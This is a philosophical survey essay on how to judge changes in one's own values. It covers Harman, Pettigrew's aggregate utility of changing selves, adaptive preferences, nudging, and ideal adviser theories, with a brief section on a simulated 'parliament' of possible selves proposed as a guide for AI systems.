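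Harman lists four facts that can defeat the inference from "I'll be glad" to "I should". The gladness may be unreasonable, may rest on misleading evidence, may come from love or attachment, or may come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last matters most for changes of value. Harman's example is joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind what others would call her laziness and wimpiness, and she likes her habit of challenging authority. The army would make her tougher, more self-assured and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value these changes. She predicts she would be glad she joined, but denies that this is a good reason to join.

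Harman concedes that the mistake is less obvious here, and her other cases don't establish it. The philosopher Philip Pettit worried that those cases show only that the principle fails where love is involved. Harman replies that once we know the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe a version restricted to other cases. But someone who wants to join the army doesn't need a principle that holds without exception. They can treat their future gladness as defeasible evidence, as Harman does with the paper.

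Whether the later self's endorsement is good evidence depends on where it comes from. A recruit might discover that she enjoys being able to rely on herself, and that what she used to call independence was mostly a dislike of being corrected. In that case she has learned something, and her change partly corrects a mistake. Or she might have grown attached to the person she became in the army. She would say "I'm glad I joined" in either case, and she might not know which had happened.

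### When both choices end in approval

Whatever its source, later approval can't choose between two options if each would produce a self who approves of it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer for her local council. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her present values. Police work leaves very little, but she knows that people tend to take on the values of their workplace, and that after training she would care more about conformity. She would then fit her job very slightly better than she would fit the conservation job now. With invented numbers, her valuations look like this:

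| | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 5 | 8 |
| Aneri after joining the police | 9 | 4 |
| Aneri after taking the conservation job | 5 | 8 |

If Aneri joined the police, she would be glad she did, by 5 points. If she went into conservation, she would also be glad, by 3 points. Under the rule "do what you will be glad you did", she should therefore take each job, but she can take only one.

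She could choose the job she would be more glad of, which means joining the police. But even if a point is worth the same to both of her possible later selves, this rule favors whichever option creates the strongest attachment. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other children considerably worse off. If she had the child, she could not bear the thought of its not existing, whereas if she stopped at four, she would feel only mildly satisfied at having been sensible. Under the rule, she should have the fifth child, which Harman thinks is plainly wrong.

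A more relaxed response, that Aneri can't go wrong because she will approve of either choice, may be right about her but doesn't hold in general. Harman's fourteen-year-old will be glad of her child if she conceives now, and if she waits, she will be glad of a different child she has in her twenties. Conceiving now would still be unreasonable.

Someone who agrees with Mill can give a better reply: the two later selves aren't always equally qualified. A parent has lived both with and without a child, while someone who stays childless has only lived without one. If only the more experienced self counts, the tie disappears. But this rule would favour change in almost every case where the changed person is content and remembers her old life. Paul's vampires have all been human, and no human has been a vampire, so only the vampires' endorsement would count. The rule also doesn't help Aneri, because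 both jobs are new to her and each later self will have done only one of them.

In other cases, the later self will disapprove whichever option the person chooses. Pettigrew's character Cheragh has spent five years imagining a great novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book won't meet them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards won't change, and she will wish she had. Judging choices by later approval therefore supports neither of Cheragh's options, whereas it supports both of the jobs Aneri could take.

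The view might do better if it applied only when the possible later selves agree. Harman considers one such principle, that you should do something if you will reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not having done it. This principle gives no advice about the cases above, so they don't count against it. Harman leaves open whether it is true. Love can make it reasonable to be glad of a worse outcome, so perhaps some reasonable aversion could make a person regret a better one.

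### Sour grapes and conditioning

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable, which he used to explain adaptive preferences. These are desires that adjust to what a person can get without her noticing. For example, a woman whose family kept her out of school may say sincerely that she never cared for books. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from the result of deliberately learning to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

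Mill's test disqualifies the fox as a judge of the grapes, because he hasn't tasted them. It may also disqualify the woman, who never had the schooling. It doesn't disqualify people who have known something better and then come to love what replaced it. At the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for example, Winston Smith loves Big Brother. He has experienced both rebellion and obedience, and he now prefers obedience.

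A defender of the later self will want to exclude Smith's verdict. She could ask him whether he approves of how his values changed as well as of the result. Many people would fail this test, including someone who enjoys her marriage but resents the pressure that led her into it. But if his conditioning was thorough enough, Smith will be grateful for it too.

She could also look at what happens when circumstances change. Elster suggested that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available, whereas preferences that come from learning don't. If someone hands the fox a ladder and he eats the grapes happily, he never really thought they were sour. A woman who has lived in both the country and the city, and still prefers the city when she is free to go back, has probably learned something about the two. This test is useful and still relies on somebody's later judgement,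 but it can't detect conditioning that lasts. If Smith remained loyal after the regime fell, the test would count his loyalty as learning.

Harman's requirement that the later preference be reasonable would exclude Smith, but only by adding a standard other than Smith's own approval. Any rule that discounts values formed by torture or deception also adds such a standard, since it relies on facts about how the values were formed. The view seems unable to exclude every case of conditioning by later approval alone. If its defenders add another condition, their case that a change was good depends partly on that condition.

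Excluding too much is also a danger. Some people dismiss a deaf person's satisfaction with her life as sour grapes, a view that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticized. On Harman's account, the deaf person's preference for her own life can be entirely reasonable, because her deafness has shaped who she is. But it doesn't follow that deafness is as good as hearing, or that parents should choose it for a baby.

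### Better off, as judged by themselves

Later approval has also become a test for public policy. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that governments and employers should sometimes steer people's choices without removing options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan they can leave. They said the aim was to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

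In many cases, a person's earlier and later selves agree, so it doesn't matter which one judges. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets around to it. When the university enrols her automatically, she is glad. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packets finally make him quit. Both Edna and Ted had wanted the result beforehand.

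The economist Sugden (2018) objected that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. As Sunstein reports the objection, one reading applies only to people like Ted, who recognize that they have a problem with self-control, and Sugden thinks there are few of them. The other relies on "latent" preferences, which a person supposedly has underneath her errors, and Sugden considers it straightforwardly paternalistic. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler openly accept a mild paternalism, and that the test is meant to limit it. He also asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, and 70% said they did. He calls this survey preliminary, and his question may have made it easier to say yes because it began by telling people that many others believe they have such a problem.

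Sunstein recognizes that some cases are harder, such as that of a woman whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She likes it and has no interest in switching. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with broad coverage, she would have liked that one just as well. She had no preference beforehand, and whichever plan she gets will pass the test. Like Aneri, she would approve of either outcome, but only her opinion of health plans has changed.

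Sunstein thinks the test is still useful here because it rules some options out. If an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria and people hate eating them, the nudge has failed. To choose among the remaining options, he suggests looking beyond the approval of the person nudged, either directly at people's welfare or at what informed people select when they choose actively. He also admits that a nudge that passes because it has changed what people want may not be entirely comforting, and he quotes the last lines of Orwell's novel to explain why.

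The difficulty is greater when the choice would transform the person making it. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has no unique answer for such choices, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that appealing directly to welfare might settle the choice, but acknowledge serious questions about whether the different lives can be compared.

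An earlier paper by the same two authors prompted Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, to look for a better test. He imagines that the government nudges a man to adopt a child, although the man prefers to remain child-free. The man adopts, bonds with the child, and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but Pettigrew thinks it shouldn't. The government has steered the man towards something he didn't want, knowing that this would make him want it.

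An obvious remedy is to require approval both before and after the nudge. The man would have objected beforehand, so this nudge now fails. But Pettigrew has another case, with these illustrative values:

| | Child-free | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Being a parent has the higher value in every row. The man wants to adopt, would be glad if he did, and would regret it if he didn't. Yet he would value his life at 12 if he adopted and at 120 if he didn't. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret. If Pettigrew is right, the case also counts against the principle that Harman left open, since both possible later selves favour adopting. A critic could reply that parenthood may only make the man judge his life more harshly, without making it any worse.

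Pettigrew repairs the test by keeping both questions but answering them with a weighted combination of the values of all the person's selves, instead of the values the person holds at the time. The nudge towards the unhappy adoption then fails the test, as Pettigrew wants. But when he applies the repaired test to the happy adoption, using numbers on which the new father values parenthood enormously, the nudge passes. Anyone who shared Pettigrew's first reaction to that case may think the test still gives too much weight to approval that the nudge itself produced.

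He does set strict conditions for using it. The government would have to know how much weight the person gives to each of his selves. If the person hasn't decided, it would need strong evidence of what he would decide, and Pettigrew expects such evidence to be hard to get. Without that restriction, a government could choose people's ends for them and rely on their gratitude. On a common account of autonomy, a person is autonomous if, on reflection, she endorses her ends and the way she came to have them. Pettigrew points out that this account gives no grounds for complaint, because the new father endorses both. He objects instead that nobody with so much power over people's lives should be shaping what they want, and he compares such influence to party propaganda in schools.

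## The view that a fully informed self decides

Your earlier self hasn't lived the new life, and your later self may have lost your sense of what the old one was like. According to ideal adviser theory, a change of values is good for you if your fully informed self, who would have neither limitation, would want you to undergo it.

Henry Sidgwick considered an idea of this kind in 1874, and Richard Brandt, John Rawls and John Harsanyi later developed versions of it. Critics have focused on the version Peter Railton published in 1986.

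### Railton's formula

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes Railton's definition. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation from "a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" while being "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". Call the actual person A and the idealized one A+. Then:

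X is good for A if and only if A+, considering A's situation, would want A to want X.

*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a passage in which Railton constructs A+ by giving A "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about his body and mind, his history, his circumstances and the relevant laws of nature. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were in A's position.

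Railton asks what A+, the fully informed self, would advise A to want, not what A+ wants for himself, because the two can differ. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson 2013; "CEV" stands for "coherent extrapolated volition") describes someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. Her informed self already knows the time, so she has no desire to look it up. Shemmer's example is a labourer who never studied mathematics. His informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants to work on a hard problem, but this hardly shows that the labourer should. If A+ is asked what A should want, he can advise the filmgoer to check the time without advising the labourer to work on the problem.

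Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, traces the theory's two attractions to separate intuitions. One is epistemological. When people correct their desires, the change looks like progress, and better information seems to explain why. Loeb's example is a thirsty man who stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison.

The other intuition is that what is good for a person should have some connection to what can motivate her. Railton wanted to avoid an account of people's good that they would find "intolerably alienating". Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this intuition needn't exclude things you don't yet want but would love once you tried them, like Horne's kiwi fruit.

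Loeb argues that no single theory can accommodate both intuitions. They might conflict because each fact we give the adviser makes her less likely to be mistaken, but may also make her less like the person she is advising. The man with the poison needs to learn only one fact, which leaves him otherwise the same, but someone choosing between two ways of life would need to learn far more.

### Why knowing a life may change the judge

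Take Clare, a lawyer of thirty who is thinking of becoming a nun in an enclosed order. If Railton is right, her good depends on what her fully informed self would want her to want. But it is hard to see how that self could become fully informed and remain a suitable judge:

1. To advise Clare, the adviser must compare life in the convent with life in the law.
2. To compare them, she must know what each would be like for Clare from the inside.
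3. She can know this only by living the lives.
4. Living either of them changes what she cares about, and therefore how the other looks to her.
5. So the preference she ends up with will depend partly on values that the lives themselves gave her.

The third step is Paul's claim about epistemic transformation, and the fourth is her claim about personal transformation. Critics of Railton relied on both claims about twenty years before her book.

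In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) acknowledges the appeal of a "birds-eye point of view" on our possible lives, but doubts that anyone could occupy it. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the doubt by contrasting lives with ice cream. Trying the liquorice doesn't give you different tastes from those you would have had if you had chosen the peach. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to other people, you need sensibilities that you would have to stifle to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin adds that Rosati doesn't prove that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine her leads to vexing problems.

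A defender might say that this demands too much. We can compare chocolate and strawberry from memory without tasting both at once, and Clare's adviser could likewise remember both lives and judge which felt better. That may well be possible, but Railton's adviser has to consider what she wants for the actual person, which depends on what she has come to care about. An adviser who ranked lives by enjoyment alone would recommend the pacifist's pill if it gave him the most enjoyable life open to him.

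### Sobel's objections

David Sobel worked out the difficulty in most detail. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), concluded that the whole approach was unworkable.

He began with the problem of too many voices. As Muehlhauser and Williamson summarize it, a person's outlook changes over time, so her fully informed self will have different views depending on when we idealize her. Suppose that Clare at twenty was ambitious and found religion faintly embarrassing. Her informed self from that year might tell her to stay in the law, while her informed self at fifty might recommend the convent. Listening to just one of them would be arbitrary, and combining their views requires a way to weigh one self's preferences against another's. Defenders would need an argument to show that all the informed selves would agree, and the fourth step above gives a reason to expect that they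 would disagree.

A second problem is that the order in which the adviser lives the lives affects what she learns from them. Sobel's example is the first kiss. You might have had yours with any of many people, and a fully informed adviser should know what each of those kisses would have been like. But once she has tried one, she can't experience any of the others as a first kiss. Whole lives raise the same problem. An adviser who remembers twenty years in a law firm can't experience convent life the way a girl does who enters at seventeen knowing almost nothing else. If the adviser lived the convent life first, she would bring those memories to the law firm instead.

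The obvious remedy is to give the adviser amnesia, so that she lives each life with no memory of the others and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel considers this the most plausible way for her to gain the experience she needs, but he doesn't think it works. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it. Clare's adviser would suddenly remember forty years in which prayer was the best part of the day and another forty in which it seemed a waste of a morning. Although she could recall everything the nun felt, she might no longer be able to take it seriously.

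Becoming fully informed might also drive the adviser mad. A defender could stipulate that she stays sane, but Sobel replies that anyone similar enough to Clare to set the standard for Clare's good might lose her mind in the process. In that case, only someone too different from Clare would stay sane, and Clare would have no suitable adviser.

Sobel's last objection is that the adviser may judge Clare's life by how far it falls short of the adviser's own. The adviser has perfect reasoning and imagination, and she has known the best lives available. She may see Clare's life much as Clare would see her own after an accident that caused severe brain damage, and conclude that Clare would be better off dead. Such advice might occasionally be correct, but the adviser might give it because Clare's life is so much worse than hers, whatever the merits of Clare's life. A concert pianist who has lost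 two fingers may despair at playing that would delight an amateur, and his despair is poor evidence of how enjoyable it is to play at that level.

These problems all arise because idealization removes limitations that, according to Sobel (quoted in Murphy 1999), "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Clare's choice matters to her partly because she has only one life and will never find out how the alternative would have gone. An adviser who has lived hundreds of lives may find it hard to care about choosing one.

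### Why the actual person might not listen

Rosati argues separately that even if a sane, fully informed adviser is possible, Clare might have no reason to heed that adviser. Rosati thinks that a person's good has to connect with what that person can care about, and that making someone fully informed doesn't guarantee that connection.

Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to be able to empathize with her friends to grasp how much this hurts them, and may then want her to be more tactful. But the woman lacks that empathy, so hearing what her adviser wants may have no more effect on her than telling someone who hates chocolate that a chocolate-loving version of him would order the pie.

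According to Shemmer, Rosati also thinks the woman could object that the adviser is "not really her". Informing someone changes her character and could introduce traits she would find repugnant. For example, an adviser who had learned from experience what combat is like might have come to enjoy it. Rosati allows that the actual person can grant the adviser authority as long as the informed standpoint still addresses the concerns that made her seek advice. But someone has to judge whether it does, and the obvious candidate is the actual person. This is close to Horne's position that Greenie chooses among her ideal selves.

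Some philosophers reject the premise that your good must be something you can care about. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for it and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, the tactless woman could benefit from learning tact even if she could not care about it. This objection to Railton's theory would then fail, but the theory would lose one of its two attractions, because it would no longer have to tie her good to her own motivation.

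Rosati objects that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, and so can't deal with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, keeps the tie to current motivations and replies that they include ideals about what kind of person to be. This reply helps if the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, because her adviser can appeal to that wish, but it doesn't help if she has no such wish.

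Shemmer describes a case that is particularly close to Clare's. A man's idealized self converts to a religion while becoming fully informed. The information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, so he would have made no mistake by remaining an unbeliever. The idealized self now wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual man to do so, even if he knew what his informed self wanted. The thirsty man's case differs because his informed self could tell him about the poison.

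### Advice, reports and models

Railton's formula already includes one reply to these difficulties, since it uses what the adviser wants for the actual person rather than what she wants for herself. This deals with the cases of the filmgoer and the labourer. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends a similar model of reasons for action against Sobel and others, arguing that it remains closely tied to the actual person's psychology. But to decide which life she wants for Clare, the adviser must still know what the lives are like and compare them. The conflict between voices, the effects of order and the problems with amnesia all remain. Having to consider Clare's circumstances might temper the adviser's contempt for ordinary lives, but she judges those circumstances by her own elevated standards.

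Shemmer also argues that nothing in the formula ensures that the adviser has goodwill towards the person she advises. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that reflects his own goals and doesn't show that more cleaning would be good for the neighbour. An adviser who wanted leisure for herself and hard labour for her actual self might simply be cruel. We could require her to be benevolent, but a benevolent person is someone who wants what is good for another, so a theory meant to define "good for" would become circular.

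Shemmer instead suggests requiring the adviser to be able, at least in principle, to justify her advice to the actual person or to someone that person reasonably trusts. This would prevent the convert from simply passing on his new faith, and Clare's adviser from recommending the convent because of something only nuns can appreciate. But Shemmer thinks the best interpretation of Railton's theory, which includes this requirement, conflicts with our ordinary idea of a person's good.

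Another reply is that the adviser does not have to live the lives at all. She could read reports from people very like Clare, or consult an accurate model of how Clare would think and feel in the convent. She would then keep one outlook, so she would have no order of lives to distort her judgement and no need for amnesia. She would also be less likely to go mad and, not having lived a superior life, would have less reason to look down on Clare's.

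Some philosophers had required less than full information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the idealized person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination. Norlin suggests that the adviser might know everything the actual person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati could accept such a theory.

If, as the third step of the argument claims, nobody can learn what a transformative experience is like without having it, an adviser who relies on reports will be missing something however much she reads. But even if she misses nothing, she still has to judge the change in values. Suppose she knows that Clare would rate her life at 9 out of 10 as a nun and at 8 as a lawyer, and that Clare would use different values to give each score. If the adviser has never lived either life, she has only Clare's present values to decide what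 to make of the scores. Pettigrew's woman who knew everything about adoption was in the same position. The adviser can therefore correct Clare's mistakes, but her opinion of the change in values will be a better-informed version of the earlier self's opinion.

### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson came to this debate from AI. They wanted to know whether Sobel's objections also threaten extrapolated volition as a guide for an AI system. They point out that Railton and the AI designers need different things. A definition of a person's good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. A designer needs only a method for estimating that good accurately enough for things to turn out well. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed extrapolated volition, commented that such theories appealed to him because they sound like procedures a machine could approximate.)

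The method they consider adapts a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions then sit in a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another. Clare's parliament might include a version extrapolated from age twenty who became a judge, another from age thirty who entered the convent, and a third who left the law to raise a family. The nun might vote for staying in the city if the judge votes for keeping an hour free each day for prayer.

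The parliament gives the conflicting voices a way to reach a decision. It also avoids the problems of amnesia and the effects of order, since each member lives only one life and never has to forget it. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that it does less about the adviser who thinks ordinary people would be better off dead, because several members could think so. They don't address Rosati's doubt about authority at length. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew how their parliaments had voted, but Clare might feel the same way and still wonder whether to obey the vote.

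They also admit that if some lives can be evaluated only by living them, no member can compare her own life with all the others. The nun and the judge, for example, each know only their own way of life, so each may overrate or underrate parts of it. This problem could defeat a definition of a person's good, but an AI designer might tolerate it if the members' combined knowledge was good enough.

The choice of members is a more serious difficulty. If most of the lives Clare could lead would drive her insane, a parliament picked at random from them might produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". But the problem would arise even if every member were sane. Suppose that each member approves of the life that formed her, as people often do, and votes simply for or against the convent. If 60 of the 100 members spent their lives in convents, the convent wins by 20 votes. If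 only 40 did, it loses by 20. Whoever chooses which lives to simulate can therefore decide the result without misleading anyone about the facts. Trading votes could lead to compromises, but the larger group would still have more bargaining power.

Simulating Clare's forty years in a convent accurately for the parliament might also require so much detail that the simulated woman would be a new person with moral claims of her own. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention this concern but don't try to resolve it.

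### Sobel's defence of idealization

Sobel criticized this tradition without becoming an opponent of it. Asarnow, in *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, calls him both a stalwart defender and a critic of subjectivism, the view that things are good for us because we value them. Sobel's 2016 book, *From Valuing to Value*, collects his papers on the subject. In a review with the same title, Bramble reports that Sobel wants to set out the view's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and to persuade readers that it remains plausible after sustained scrutiny. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, discuss a definition of subjectivism on which "warrantless attitudes" make things good for a person. A subjectivist of this kind can't decide between Clare's two sets of values by saying that one of them reflects what is really worth caring about.

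David Enoch argued that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize. You charge the battery in your watch because there is a correct time, which the watch might fail to show. If the time were whatever your watch showed, you would have no reason to charge it. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve the desires first.

Sobel replies by comparing idealization to a taste test. To find out which ice cream you like best, a careful tester might have you cleanse your palate between samples and vary the order of the flavours. She wants you to taste each flavour as it really is, and she can want this without believing in a correct favourite that is independent of what you like. In the same way, Sobel says, we inform a person's desires so that they respond to the real options. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart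 without knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. In a sense, she doesn't want the marriage she would actually have. Dorsey agrees that subjectivism itself calls for idealized attitudes, but he thinks most subjectivists have idealized them in the wrong way.

This is a good answer to Enoch, but it makes the problem of transformative experience more pressing. Sobel idealizes because doing so is supposed to give a perfect forecast of what each option would be like, and he accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't give one. In a footnote he mentions the first kisses again, as one of several serious criticisms his article doesn't try to answer. He still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

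A more cautious subjectivist could avoid the forecast. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin, who gives authority to what a person actually wants for its own sake and uses information only to find out what would satisfy those wants. On this view, nobody has to live other lives to advise Clare, and the thirsty man still has good reason not to drink the poison. But the view starts from Clare's current desires, so it offers no independent basis for judging whether she would do well to exchange them for a nun's.

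Alternatively, a defender of Railton could accept that his theory sometimes gives no answer. If every sane, informed version of Clare would want the same thing for her, that thing is good for her. If some would want her to enter the convent and others would not, neither life is better for her than the other. This is coherent, since some pairs of lives may have no ranking. But Clare's informed selves are much less likely to agree about whether she should become a nun than about matters such as poison.

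## Counting the values of every self

Clare's selves may go on disagreeing however well informed they become. Pettigrew responds to disagreements like this by treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and asking what the group as a whole values, rather than looking for one self whose verdict is final. He calls his answer the Aggregate Utility Solution. A committee faces a similar problem when it combines the forecasts of many climate scientists into one. The present self works out the result on behalf of the whole group, whose members don't bargain or vote as those in a parliament of possible selves do.

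### The formula

Pettigrew separates a person's local utilities, which measure how much she values things at one time, from the global utilities she should use to make decisions. A global utility is a weighted average of local ones. In lightly simplified notation, the value of an act is:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) × Σᵢ αₛᵢ × Uₛᵢ(a and wₛ)

Here a is the act, s runs over the possible states, and i runs over past, present and future times. A state includes how the world goes, wₛ, and the values the person holds at each time in her life. P(s if a) is the probability she now gives to state s, supposing that she does a. Uₛᵢ is her local utility function at time i in state s, and αₛᵢ is the weight of the self who has it. The weights within each state lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

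The probabilities represent her uncertainty about who she will become. Suppose the child-free person from the numerical case, who now values being a parent at 4, thinks there is a 70% chance she will come to value it at 9 and a 30% chance she will come to value it at 3. If she gives her present and later selves equal weight, being a parent has a global utility of 6.5 in the first state and 3.5 in the second. Its expected global utility is then 0.7 × 6.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 5.6.

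She averages her selves' values but uses only her present beliefs for the probabilities, because all her selves want their beliefs to be accurate. If she has taken account of whatever evidence the other selves' beliefs provide, they have no complaint. Values are different, according to Pettigrew. If I choose a restaurant for a group by my own tastes, even after noting everyone else's, the others can fairly object.

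This assumes that values don't all aim at a single truth. Pettigrew accepts some facts about value, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But for every conflict between selves to be a dispute about the facts, there would also have to be a fact about exactly how much better a life among books is than a life in nature, and he finds that implausible.

### Why an average

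Two selves can agree on an option for incompatible reasons. Pettigrew describes two friends, Maura and Noni, who can stay at home or see a film called *Washington*. Each values staying at home at 0. The film may be a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% sure it is the biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure it is the drama. Each expects a value of 1 from going, so both want to go. But whichever film it is, one of them will value it at 3 and the other at −5, an average of −1.

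The result therefore depends on whether we count "seeing *Washington*" as one outcome or two. Pettigrew recommends describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. Here that means counting the two films separately, so the average favours staying at home. Similarly, an earlier and a later self who both approve of a change may be approving of different things.

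His argument for averaging starts from the idea that a compromise should depart from people's views no further than it has to. He measures the distance between two sets of scores like the distance between two points on a map, and defends this measure with five conditions on any good measure of disagreement. A theorem then shows that if a compromise isn't a weighted average of the members' scores, some alternative is closer to every member, and that this never happens if it is a weighted average.

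The child-free self scores staying child-free at 10 and becoming a parent at 4, while the parent she might become scores them at 2 and 9. The plain average, 6 for staying child-free and 6.5 for becoming a parent, is closer to both selves' scores than a score of 4 for each life would be. In straight-line distance, the average is about 4.7 from each self's scores, while scoring both lives at 4 is 6 from the earlier self's and about 5.4 from the later self's.

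The theorem doesn't help with choosing the weights. Weights of 1 and 0 for the earlier self both pass the test, so the theorem doesn't rule out letting one self decide everything. It also concerns a fixed group of people with opinions about the same things, whereas a person's choice partly determines which selves she will have.

### Which selves have a say

Let w be the earlier self's weight and 1 − w the later self's. If both selves judge both lives, staying scores 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, and changing scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w. Changing scores higher if w is below 7/13, or about 0.54.

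But if the person stays child-free, the parent never exists, and her later self still scores staying at 10. If only the selves who would live a life get to judge it, staying scores 10 whatever the weights are. Changing still scores 9 − 5w, which is at most 9, so staying always wins, even if the earlier self gives herself no weight (w = 0).

Only this second calculation matches Pettigrew's definition, in which the selves in a state judge only the world of that state. He applies it this way to Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation work. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value police work at 10 and conservation at 1. Leaving out her past selves and giving her present self a weight of α, he scores police work at 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation at 5α + 5(1 − α), which is 5. She should therefore join the police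 if α is below 5/7. This calculation leaves out the value of 1 that she would give conservation as a police officer. Including it would raise the threshold to 9/11.

There is a good reason to leave out the values of a merely possible self. If someone stays child-free, the parent they would have become never exists and so can't suffer from the choice. If merely possible selves could object to the lives that prevented them from existing, everyone who declined to become a vampire in Paul's example would face an objection from the vampire they would have become.

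Leaving them out causes a problem, though. Whether a change wins now depends partly on how highly the new self rates her life, not only on which life she prefers. This is why the weighted test for nudges rejected the adoption that would leave a man valuing either life far less. But this dependence also favours changes that make people very easy to please. Suppose the pacifist scores his present life at 10 and a life of killing at −90, and that the pill would make him score killing at 200. The pill then wins if his present self has a weight below about 0.66. He could give his present self more weight, but for any weight below 1, a strong enough pill would still win.

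Pettigrew had made a proposal in 2014 that deals better with part of this problem. In the blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, he gives the present self sole authority over what she regards as objectively good or bad, and adds up the values of present and future selves on everything else. Three of his cases show how this works:

- A liberal expects to drift to the right, and can choose now what his country's immigration policy will be in twenty years. He should choose a liberal policy, because he thinks his later opinion will be wrong.
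- Someone who loves Disney water parks could pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new one. He knows he will have lost interest by then, so he shouldn't pay.
- Someone must decide now whether to take his dream job abroad in twenty years, which would end a friendship that he will by then value more than the job. Both sets of values count, and it matters how long he will hold each.

Under this proposal, the killer's belief that killing is good would not influence the pacifist's decision, although his enjoyment of killing still would. The proposal also lets the earlier self's views decide moral questions, which is a problem if she is the one who is mistaken. For example, the man who believed that women shouldn't vote would give no weight to the better opinion he came to hold later.

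### Putting two selves on one scale

All these sums assume that a point means the same thing to both selves. To measure how much one self values an outcome, we can offer her a choice between having it for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst outcomes on her list. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best outcome, her score is 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. But those endpoints are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. A scale from −100 to 100 would describe her values equally well.

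The choice of scale can determine whether changing wins. The table shows how small the earlier self's weight must be for changing to win with the original scores, with the parent's scores doubled to 4 and 18, and with 2 points added to each of her original scores, making them 4 and 11. Neither adjustment alters which life the parent prefers or which gambles she would accept.

| Who judges | Original scores | Parent's scores doubled | 2 points added to the parent's scores |
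|---|---|---|---|
| Both possible selves judge both lives | Below 7/13 | Below 0.7 | Below 7/13 |
| Only the selves who would live a life judge it | Changing never wins | Below 4/7 | Below 1/7 |

Adding 2 points to all the parent's scores makes no difference if she judges both lives, because both gain equally. But if she judges only the life she would lead, only that life gains, so Pettigrew needs the two scales to share a zero as well as a unit.

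He considers several ways to do this. One is to give every self's worst outcome a 0 and her best a 1. But if a man called Michael keeps imagining more horrible tortures, each new worst outcome gets the 0, and the scores of everything between it and his best outcome rise. The method would then imply that he values lemon ice cream more because he has thought of a worse torture. A new parent would be in a similar position, since she can now imagine losing her child.

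The economist John Harsanyi suggested relying on empathy. If you can judge whether you would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, you can put Ben's and Camille's values on your own scale. Pettigrew doubts that this works when the other person is your own transformed self, because Paul's central claim is that you can't take up that self's point of view.

We could also look for something that the change leaves alone. Aneri might say that she values chocolate ice cream as much as she did before she joined the police, but she has to score whole lives, each of which includes a career, and she now values the careers differently. The difference in value between a life with chocolate and an otherwise identical life with vanilla may have stayed the same, which would fix the unit of her scale but not the zero.

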